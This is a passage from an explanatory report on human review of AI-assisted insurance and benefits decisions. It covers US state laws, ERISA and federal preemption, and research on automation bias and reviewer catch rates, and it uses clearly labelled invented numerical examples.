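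| California, SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A physician or other licensed professional, competent in the clinical issues, decides any denial, delay or change | Assess the tool periodically for accuracy |
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | A licensed health professional decides denials after reviewing the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Give the patient the reviewer's credentials, and report the share of denials that AI aided |
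| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides denials and downgrades | Explain the decision in writing, and attest to the reviewer's qualifications |
| Alabama, SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | A professional competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation decides any denial, delay or change | Certify yearly that the AI meets set standards |
| Colorado, HB 26-1139 | January 1, 2027 | A competent licensed professional reviews and approves the denial | Describe the oversight process to regulators |
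| Georgia, SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer participates in a review before the denial | No explicit duty to disclose AI use |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment | Disclose AI use to the state and on the insurer's website |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A person reviews every decision to downcode a claim | Don't use algorithms to bypass the billing information submitted |

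A clinical peer is usually a clinician in the same or a similar field as the one who ordered the treatment. Downcoding means paying a claim as if the provider had billed for a cheaper service. The Illinois law is therefore about payment after treatment, while the other laws are mainly about whether to approve treatment as medically necessary. Illinois already had a separate law under which only a clinical peer can refuse care as medically unnecessary.

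Several of these laws prohibit using AI as the "sole" basis for a refusal. This test is weak by itself, because an insurer might pass it with the kind of token gesture that the EU's guidelines reject. The stronger laws also set requirements for the person reviewing the case. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws Limiting Use of Artificial* (2026) describes Washington's law, which lists what the reviewer has to examine. Utah's law prohibits the reviewer from relying solely on recommendations from any other source, whether an AI or a colleague.

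Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) sets an unusually relevant standard of competence. The professional must be able to evaluate the AI's recommendation for the specific patient, so a doctor who knows the medicine but doesn't know how the tool reaches its conclusions might fall short. But the enforcement is much weaker. An insurer can satisfy these requirements with an attestation from a representative, who may reasonably rely on internal policies and outside suppliers. The state can order a correction plan after a first violation. It can impose a fine of up to $5,000 only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, for which it can also suspend or revoke the insurer's license.

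Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* requires the AI system to keep audit logs. The insurer must tell the state at which points it uses AI, what qualifications the reviewers have and whether a human must approve an adverse decision. The bill also explicitly allows AI to speed up approvals.

The Alabama, Colorado and Georgia laws set no minimum time for a review. Utah's law sets maximum times for a decision, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Patients need quick answers, but a deadline without enough staff leaves reviewers less time for each file.

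The bigger gap is in what these laws cover. KFF points out that nearly all the state laws concern decisions about medical necessity. They don't necessarily apply when, for example, an insurer refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment. In many states, software could refuse such a claim by itself, and it could be wrong about what the plan excludes.

### Georgia's clinical peer

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, as enacted, allows AI to "participate in decision-making processes". It prohibits AI from issuing an adverse determination to a patient until a natural person who qualifies as a review agent or review entity has conducted a review in which a clinical peer participated. Silverboard and colleagues and RISE Health both describe the law as requiring a licensed provider to review and approve a denial, but the enacted text doesn't use the word "approve".

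The reviewer therefore doesn't have to be the clinical peer. An insurer could have an administrator run the review and ask a doctor one question. The law doesn't specify how much of the file the doctor has to read, or whether the doctor must sign the result. Read literally, it also lets the software issue the refusal after the review.

The patient's main protection is the next sentence, under which AI can't "supersede the judgment" of the clinical peer. If the doctor thinks the treatment is necessary and the software recommends refusing it, the doctor's judgment prevails. This helps only if the doctor has formed a judgment, because a doctor who glances at a summary and raises no objection has technically not been superseded.

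An earlier draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, prohibited AI from being the "sole basis" of an adverse determination. The final version is better in one respect, because it requires a review first, with a clinician taking part. But it specifies the order of these steps more clearly than what the clinician must do, so Georgia's courts or insurance regulator may have to decide how much participation is enough. A careful insurer would have the clinical peer approve each denial, as the summaries describe.

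### Employers' self-insured plans

Most American workers with health insurance through their job are in a self-insured plan, which means the employer pays the medical bills from its own funds. The employer often hires an insurance company to run the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law from 1974, exempts these plans from most state insurance laws, and KFF expects ERISA to override state AI laws on claims review too. If two neighbors in Seattle have cards from the same insurer and their requests go through the same software, Washington's new law might protect only the one whose plan is not self-insured.

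Workers in self-insured plans still have some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, and federal law lets patients appeal denied claims to a reviewer independent of the plan. But the government has not explained what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI. Employers also have a fiduciary duty to monitor the companies they hire, but workers have so far not won lawsuits to enforce that duty for health plans.

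One case shows that the federal rules can apply to automated refusals. The US Department of Labor sued a large plan administrator, alleging that it denied claims in bulk without checking whether each patient's treatment was medically necessary. The process was automated but may not have involved AI. The case was settled with a fund for the affected patients, so the court never ruled on how much human review ERISA requires.

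### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Congress left a ten-year ban on state AI regulation out of the 2025 budget law, and a later effort to add one to the annual defense bill also appeared to fail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House issued recommendations to Congress for a national standard.

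In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement based on the theory that federal regulation already overrides a law like Colorado's broad AI Act where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed that law. The replacement, which the governor signed in May, relies mainly on notices. Colorado has a separate law on health insurance decisions.

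None of this has removed the state laws in the table. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observed on November 29 that Congress had not enacted any of the past year's main attempts, which all came from the White House or a federal agency. National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state law, but the threat of a lawsuit could still push states toward weaker rules. Such pressure seems plausible, though seven states went on to pass laws on health insurance decisions in 2026.

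The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would probably leave these laws alone too. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve state rules for deployers, such as an insurer that uses AI to review claims. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed also keeping any state law that is more protective than the federal one. The House sent the bill to committee in July. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

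Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally doesn't override state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal AI law might therefore leave state rules on claims reviewers in place even if it overrode other state AI laws.

### Wholly favorable decisions

AI suppliers can apply the same rule through their contracts. Anthropic waives its requirement for a qualified human reviewer, where the law permits, if the AI's recommendation is "wholly favorable" to the person and falls into one of four groups:

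- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorization for treatment that the patient's clinician ordered
- finding someone eligible for a healthcare program or service
- giving someone a public benefit or service, or letting them keep it.

A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't count as wholly favorable. If a doctor orders 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves eight, the insurer could record that as an approval, even though the patient has lost 12 sessions. Under Anthropic's rule, a qualified person has to look at that recommendation first.

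State laws treat partial approvals less consistently. Alabama's and California's laws cover requests that an insurer modifies, and Iowa's covers downgrades. Colorado requires human approval for a "denial", so an insurer there might argue that granting eight of 20 requested sessions is an approval.

Anthropic's list leaves out underwriting, one of the most familiar uses of automatic approval. A life insurer that used Claude to approve healthy applicants would therefore need a qualified reviewer for each one, even when the applicant got the best price available. The insurer could avoid this if the model only applied a fixed formula. The omission makes some sense, because an underwriting approval comes with a price, and it is hard to tell whether that price wholly favors the applicant.

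### An invented example with 10,000 claims

A simple calculation shows why insurers like this rule, and why it is not enough by itself. All of the numbers are invented. An insurer receives 10,000 claims that average $800 each, and 9,000 of them are valid. Its model sorts them like this:

| | Valid claims | Invalid claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 8,500 | 100 | 8,600 |
| Model recommends refusing | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
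| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A human review costs $25, so reviewing all 8,600 approvals would cost $215,000. Even if the reviewers caught all 100 wrongful approvals, the insurer would save only $80,000, or $800 per claim, so it is cheaper to pay those claims. For the reviews to cover their cost, at least one approval in 32 would have to be wrong ($25 divided by $800), and here only one in 86 is.

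Reviewing the 1,400 recommended refusals costs only $35,000, and more than a third of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 300 of the 500 wrongful refusals, at a cost of about $117 each, and 200 people with valid claims still get nothing. For the customers, this is a good use of $35,000, because it gets them $240,000 they are owed.

For the insurer, every correction costs $800, so the review adds $240,000 in claims on top of the $35,000 for the reviewers. Halving the time for each review would save $17,500 in wages. If the faster pace also cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%, the insurer would pay 150 fewer valid claims and save another $120,000. Reviews could become careless without anyone intending it, for example if a manager saw that faster reviewers had lower costs and asked the others to speed up.

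The insurer also faces costs that weaken this incentive, because customers can appeal, sue or leave, and regulators can investigate. In this example, though, a single $5,000 fine like Alabama's would cost the insurer about as much as six valid claims, so the threat to its license matters far more. The incentive also differs in a self-insured plan, where the employer pays the claims and the administrator earns a fee. The administrator may still want to show the employer that it keeps costs down.

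The calculation leaves out false overrides. If reviewers also wrongly approved 5% of the 900 invalid claims, the insurer would pay another $36,000. The calculation also assumes that all claims cost about the same. If the wrongful approvals were mostly for expensive treatments and averaged more than $2,150, reviewing every approval would be worth the cost. Reviewing only the large approvals would cost even less.

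Even when most approvals aren't worth reviewing, the insurer should check a random sample. Reviewing 400 of them would cost $10,000 and would turn up about five errors if the model worked as expected. Finding 20 would suggest that something had gone wrong. Without a sample, the insurer could approve invalid claims for years and not know how many.

### Approvals that someone later takes back

An approval that looks wholly favorable when an agency makes it can later harm the person, which weakens the case for automatic approval. A benefits agency might automatically approve $400 a month for a family, find a year later that it misread their income and demand $4,800 back. By then the family has spent the money on food and rent, and would probably have been better off if a person had checked the file at the start.

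The same problem arises in insurance, where an insurer can pay a hospital automatically and later decide that it paid too much, or approve a treatment and then refuse to pay for it. The Washington State Medical Association's *2026 session recap* (2026) says the state's new law also clarifies an existing ban on going back on a prior authorization. The consequences can be harsher in life insurance, where US insurers can generally contest a policy during its first two years if the applicant misstated something important. An error that an underwriter might have cleared up with one phone call can then come out when the family makes a claim after the customer's death.

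A sensible rule would treat any decision to take money back as a new adverse decision and require a person to review it before the demand goes out. It could also require a count of how often automatically approved money is later taken back. If this happens often, the system is granting people money on conditions they don't know about.

### Fraud flags and other delays

An insurer can also delay a payment without refusing it. For example, a homeowner might claim $9,000 for a burst pipe. A model flags the claim as possible fraud, and the insurer asks for receipts, then photographs, then an inspection. After three months the insurer still hasn't refused the claim, so a rule that a person must review refusals doesn't require anyone to have checked the flag. Some claimants will give up or accept a smaller payment.

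Alabama's and California's laws require a professional to decide on delays as well as denials, but only delays based on medical necessity. They wouldn't help the homeowner or a patient whose claim is on hold for suspected fraud. Iowa's law doesn't allow AI to be the sole basis for delaying a request for treatment, but it requires a qualified reviewer only for denials and downgrades. Many states have separate deadlines for paying insurance claims, which can help, though a request for more information often suspends the deadline.

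Bill Curry, the Oklahoma farmer, is a similar case. He never went back to fill in the clinic's form, so there may never be a refusal for a clinician to review. To catch cases like his, a company would need to have a person review any case left open too long, whatever the model recommends.

### People who never appeal

An appeal can be a good second check on a denial. The patient can add a letter from their doctor or correct a mistake in the file, so the second reviewer may have better information than the first. If the appeal fails, patients with private insurance can usually take the denial to an independent outside reviewer. AI may make appealing easier. KFF reports that companies now offer tools, some of them free, that write appeal letters from a patient's records and plan documents.

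But most people don't appeal. In the invented example, 200 people with valid claims were still refused after human review. If 20 of them appeal and 15 win, 185 people still don't get the money they are owed. People with strong cases may give up because they are too ill to deal with the paperwork or assume that the insurer must be right. Appeals therefore can't make up for poor earlier review, and a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the original decisions were correct.

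KFF notes that insurers' AI can learn from historical claims outcomes. If this insurer's model does, those 185 refusals will look correct in the data unless someone checks them, and the model may learn to refuse similar claims.

The second check is also weaker if it uses the same software as the first. A reviewer on appeal who reads the same AI summary as the first reviewer may miss the same test result. A Louisiana bill that died in May 2026 would have banned AI from any later review of a refusal that involved AI, and given patients copies of the relevant documents. Other states could require the second reviewer to start from the original records, which would make the appeal more independent while still allowing some use of AI.

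Regulators can look for problems without waiting for anyone to appeal. Since June 2026, insurers in Maryland have had to report their adverse decisions every quarter, including whether they used AI, and the state can investigate a significant increase. These reports could reveal a sudden rise in refusals but not which ones were wrong, so someone would still have to review a sample of the files.

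## How well reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A reviewer with the training, the file and the authority to change a recommendation can still approve a wrong one. Researchers have studied how often this happens, though more often with loans, bail hearings and child protection calls than with insurance claims. Their results depend on two rates: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. A reviewer who corrects many errors can still make the decisions worse overall by wrongly changing more recommendations that were correct.

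### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Suppose a claims doctor reviewing a request for a spinal injection sees the recommendation "refuse, no record of physiotherapy". The doctor checks the summary, finds no physiotherapy and agrees, but page 40 of a scanned file records six sessions. In this example of automation bias, the doctor could have found the error but stopped looking because the recommendation had already supplied an answer and the summary seemed to confirm it.

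De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. Reviewers make commission errors when they act on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caseworker who reads only the flagged lines of a food-aid application may not notice that the family forgot to claim its childcare costs. Earlier research linked over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, and found less of it among people who expected to answer for their decisions.

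Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to distrust software too much after seeing it make mistakes. A reviewer who has twice seen the software confuse two drugs may start to reject its other recommendations about prescriptions, including correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the right answer, and aversion in forecasting, where every method makes mistakes. Benefits and insurance decisions involve both kinds of task. A reviewer may have to check whether a household's income is above the limit, which the file should show, or predict whether a patient will still need nursing care in three weeks.

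Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In a series of experiments in the Netherlands, participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the same teacher. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it about as often as those who believed it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

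A third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the same officials will behave five years later.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They followed the discriminatory system about as often as the fair one. One likely reason is that discrimination is a pattern across many cases, while a reviewer sees one case at a time. A single refused loan to a woman with a middling income looks much like any other borderline refusal. An organization that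 wants to find discrimination therefore has to compare outcomes across groups rather than rely on people reviewing individual files.

### When review improves accuracy

Whether a review makes decisions more accurate depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong
- *d*, the catch rate
- *f*, the false override rate.

Without a review, the share of correct decisions is 1 − *e*. Reviewers then correct *e* × *d* of all cases and spoil (1 − *e*) × *f* of them. If both kinds of error are equally bad, review helps only if

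*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers correct 40% of its errors but wrongly change 3% of its correct recommendations, they fix 2.0% of all cases (5% × 40%) and spoil 2.85% (95% × 3%). Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. The system makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a low rate of wrong changes can outweigh the corrections.

The table shows how low the false override rate must be for review to improve accuracy.

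| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Highest false override rate if reviewers catch 40% | If they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

As a system improves, review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those, review lowers overall accuracy if they also spoil more than about one in 250 of the correct ones. A reviewer who never changed a recommendation would stay under that limit but would catch no mistakes.

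The benefit of review depends on the error rate among the cases sent to reviewers, so the choice of cases matters a great deal. In the earlier invented example with 10,000 claims, the model recommended refusing 1,400, and 500 of those recommendations were wrong. Reviewers who caught 60% of the errors and wrongly approved 5% of the invalid claims would correct 300 decisions and introduce 45 new errors, a large improvement. Of the model's 8,600 approvals, only 100 were wrong. The same reviewers would correct at most 60 of these, so they would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly refused more than 60 of the 8,500 valid claims, or about 0.7%.

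Telling reviewers to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because they then override more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Suppose the reviewers facing a 5% error rate now catch 60% of errors instead of 40%, but their false override rate rises from 3% to 6%. They correct 3.0% of all cases and spoil 5.7%, so accuracy falls further. To catch more errors without overriding more correct recommendations, reviewers need help telling good recommendations from bad ones, such as better records, more time or more expertise.

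The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error corrects it. This is true if the only choices are to approve or refuse. But when the decision is an amount, a caseworker may notice that a benefit of $310 is wrong and change it to $290, although the correct figure is $340.

### When one error is worse than the other

Most people would consider it worse to refuse a sick patient's treatment than to pay for an unnecessary one. To include this, multiply each side of the condition by the cost of the error. When reviewers check recommended refusals, each catch prevents a wrongful refusal and each false override causes a wrongful approval. Review is then worthwhile if

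*e* × *d* × cost of a wrongful refusal > (1 − *e*) × *f* × cost of a wrongful approval.

With the first set of numbers (5%, 40% and 3%), review reduced accuracy because it added 2.85 errors for every 2.0 it corrected. It still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrongful approval. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, a wrongful refusal has to be about 7.4 times as bad. A ratio that high is plausible for a cancer treatment but probably not for a $60 claim for a cracked windscreen.

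When reviewers check recommended approvals instead of refusals, catching a mistake prevents the less serious error, a wrongful approval, while a false override causes the more serious one, a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad, reviewers must correct more than two wrongful approvals for each sound one they overturn in order to do more good than harm. This is a further reason to have people check refusals rather than approvals.

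These calculations leave out reviewers' wages and the harm from making people wait. They also leave out reasons for human review other than accuracy, such as having someone who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

### Experiments with loan and bail decisions

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of showing people an algorithm's prediction. In March 2019, they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A group of 732 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan, and 1,156 predicted whether defendants released before trial would be arrested again or miss their court date. Each person judged 40 real cases with known outcomes.

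Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. If a borrower repaid, a prediction of 0% risk scored 1, 50% scored 0.75 and 100% scored 0. The average scores were as follows.

| Who made the prediction | Loans | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.802 | 0.774 |
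| People who made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and could revise | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction and learned the outcome after each case | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75, so people without help did barely better, if at all. The algorithm improved people's predictions in almost every condition, but no group did as well as the algorithm alone. On average, participants made the algorithm's predictions worse when they changed them.

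For oversight, the more worrying result is that participants couldn't tell when they or the algorithm were doing well. Those who felt more confident were no more accurate, and in two of the loan conditions they were less accurate. Participants generally did not rely more on the algorithm when its predictions were better. The one exception was the loan group that saw an explanation along with the prediction, but explanations did not have this effect for bail decisions.

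Participants also weighed the algorithm's predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than the typical unaided guess, they gave it about as much weight as their own judgment if the defendant was Black, but only 12% of the weight if the defendant was white. This difference shrank by more than four fifths when participants made their own prediction first.

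The experiment is a limited guide to how claims reviewers perform. The participants were not loan officers or judges. They also had little information that the algorithm lacked, because the loan profiles contained the same seven facts the algorithm used. By contrast, a caseworker can phone the applicant, and a claims doctor can read the clinical notes. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people can predict better than an algorithm using the same data, which is when review helps least.

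*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment with 2,140 participants, again members of the public. The experiment separated estimating a risk, such as the chance that a borrower won't repay, from deciding how much risk to accept, given the good that a loan would do. People usually do both together. The algorithm improved participants' estimates but also changed their decisions. In a simulation of government loans for home improvements, people who saw risk scores became less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

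The same thing could happen in a benefits office. If a caseworker's screen shows the risk of a payment error but not the risk that a family will go without food, the caseworker might focus on overpayment and ask for more documents in every borderline case, even if the scores are accurate. Neither the catch rate nor the accuracy condition would show this problem, because the caseworker has not misjudged any fact. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses results like these in a broader argument against relying on human oversight.

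### People and AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary, so they could average the differences across experiments that used different scores.

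People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a claims reviewer usually does. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

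When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AIs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
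| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the AI got four fewer answers right per 100 than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, and 17 more on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This supports requirements for professional competence, like those in many of the state insurance laws. It also suggests that a reviewer's competence has to be judged relative to the system being reviewed. A general practitioner might improve a weak system's recommendations on spinal surgery but make a strong system's worse.

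These experiments mostly predate the widespread use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

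The results are reasonably good evidence that the older pattern persisted after language models arrived. They are weaker evidence about insurance or benefits, because the averages mix very different tasks and count speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which is slow to appear, many of the models in it are probably weaker than those on sale now. When a model is more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, so it is harder for them to improve on its results.

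In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. Despite the losses, a higher test score for the AI isn't enough reason for an organization to remove the person. The test may leave out the unusual cases that matter most, and an AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when its data feed breaks.

### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

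A data feed broke in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The tool marked a call for mandatory investigation if the risk of the child later being removed from home was above a certain level, but a worker could skip the investigation with a supervisor's approval.

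The county later discovered that a fault had caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool had shown some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. They used records from before the tool was introduced and from its first 17 months. This let them study experienced staff making real decisions with faulty advice, which no researcher could ethically arrange.

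The workers did pay attention to the tool, investigating 58% of the highest-risk calls before it was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they didn't always follow it. They investigated 66% of the calls it marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They left the other 43% of the mistakenly marked calls uninvestigated, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time.

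Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated calls they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in the same range, which suggests that they chose well.

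A "wrong" score here is one that the tool would not have produced with the right data, which is different from a wrong decision about a child. Workers were also supposed to consider more than the risk score, so they may have been right to override some of the correct scores. For these reasons, the 43% should not be read as a catch rate for insurance claims.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped the workers. They had heard the call, and they could open the original records, which still showed the family history that the tool had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. By contrast, the people in the 2019 loan experiment had almost no information of their own. This difference in information seems to matter more than whether reviewers are professionals, because the Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals and still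 followed unfair advice.

The third condition may not last. A county can keep its records open to staff indefinitely, but workers who learned the job without the tool eventually retire, and their replacements may never have assessed a call without a score. An insurer that replaces its manual reviews with AI recommendations will face the same problem within a few years unless it has new reviewers decide some cases without the AI.

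### What raises the catch rate

Asking reviewers to reach a view before they see the recommendation has the most direct experimental support of the remedies here. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, showing people the algorithm's prediction closed 68% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, while having them predict first closed 82%. For bail, the figures were 46% and 60%. Part of the benefit was training, because people's first guesses also became better than those of participants who never saw the algorithm.

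A claims doctor who decides each case independently does as much work as before the insurer bought the software, so a manager will be tempted to let the doctor enter a quick guess. An insurer could require independent decisions only for expensive or irreversible refusals, or for a random tenth of cases to keep reviewers in practice.

A second approach is to show the evidence and withhold the verdict. The software could replace "refuse, no record of physiotherapy" with the insurer's physiotherapy requirement, the pages that mention physiotherapy and a list of pages it could not read. The doctor would then have to decide whether the patient met the requirement. In the earlier example, a note that pages 35 to 50 were unreadable could alone have prevented the mistake.

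Explaining the AI's verdict to reviewers has a mixed record. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation might have helped the Allegheny workers spot the fault, or might have looked so complete that they stopped opening the original records. Evidence that sends reviewers back to the file should carry less of this risk, but the experiments described here did not test that directly.

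A related option is to divide the task, so that software extracts dates and income from an application, for example, and a caseworker judges whether the applicant had a good reason for leaving a job. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The newer analysis links some division of labor to better results. The caseworker still needs a way to check the extracted income, because an undetected error there will affect the decision.

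Lighter workloads should help too, because time pressure is linked to over-reliance. A reviewer with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including breaks. With 40 files, the reviewer has 12 minutes and could realistically open the original records. Sending fewer cases to review is one way to make this possible, but only if the software selects them well.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Some insurers' doctors have reportedly spent even less time on a claim. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and check those answers, or to focus on borderline grades.

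Their work also draws attention to motivation, which the legal tests of meaningful review mostly leave out. A reviewer who has the knowledge and power to correct an error must also be alert and want to do the job properly. Both are hard to sustain in repetitive work where most recommendations are right. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections had any effect.

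The researchers then added a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples, which gave them more contact with each other. But the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, because the assistant received their feedback only once, and a better interface could not fix that. An insurer has the same problem if its doctors correct a recurring error every week and nobody changes the model.

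Neither of these studies measured how many errors people caught, so they are better evidence about why reviewers lose interest than about how much a particular change would improve their decisions. Feedback doesn't always improve decisions. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the outcome after each case did worse than those who didn't. They saw that each borrower had either repaid or not, and began to predict 0% or 100% too often. Reviewers probably learn more from a summary of 50 similar cases than from the result of the last one.

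Organizations can also make it easier to disagree with the machine. If agreeing takes one click and overriding requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree. Requiring a short reason for both choices would make the effort more equal. The Allegheny workers overrode a third of the mandatory marks despite the extra step, but they were deciding whether a child might be in danger. Someone processing dental claims may be less persistent.

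### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of recommendations a reviewer changes, is the easiest number to collect because the software already records what it recommended and what the reviewer decided. But it counts good and bad overrides together. If two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and each changes 40 of the 1,000, both have an override rate of 4%, even if one corrected 40 errors and the other changed 40 correct recommendations.

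| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Errors left at the end | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40 | 0 | 10 | 4% |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 35 | 80 | 4% |

Reviewer A removes most of the errors, while Reviewer B adds more than they remove. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because a reviewer who is short of it at the end of the month can reach it by changing recommendations at random.

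A very low override rate can still be informative if there is an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. The share of the system's errors that reviewers catch cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, even if every override is correct.

From 2014, Poland's public job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based partly on an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. If the software had put 10% of people in the wrong profile, the clerks would have corrected at most 5.8% of its errors. For them to have caught even half of the errors, the software would have had to be right almost 99% of the time, which is hard to believe of a system that reduced people's job prospects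 to three categories after a short interview.

The number alone doesn't show why clerks changed so little. They may have agreed with the profiles, lacked time to question them or worried about justifying a change to a supervisor. Each of these problems would need a different remedy. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

Review times are also a limited way to detect automation bias. An insurer can use them to find a reviewer who approves a 60-page file in four seconds, but not to tell whether a reviewer who took ten minutes read the right page.

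### Planted errors and blind second reviews

An organization can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It takes cases where experts have already agreed on the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%.

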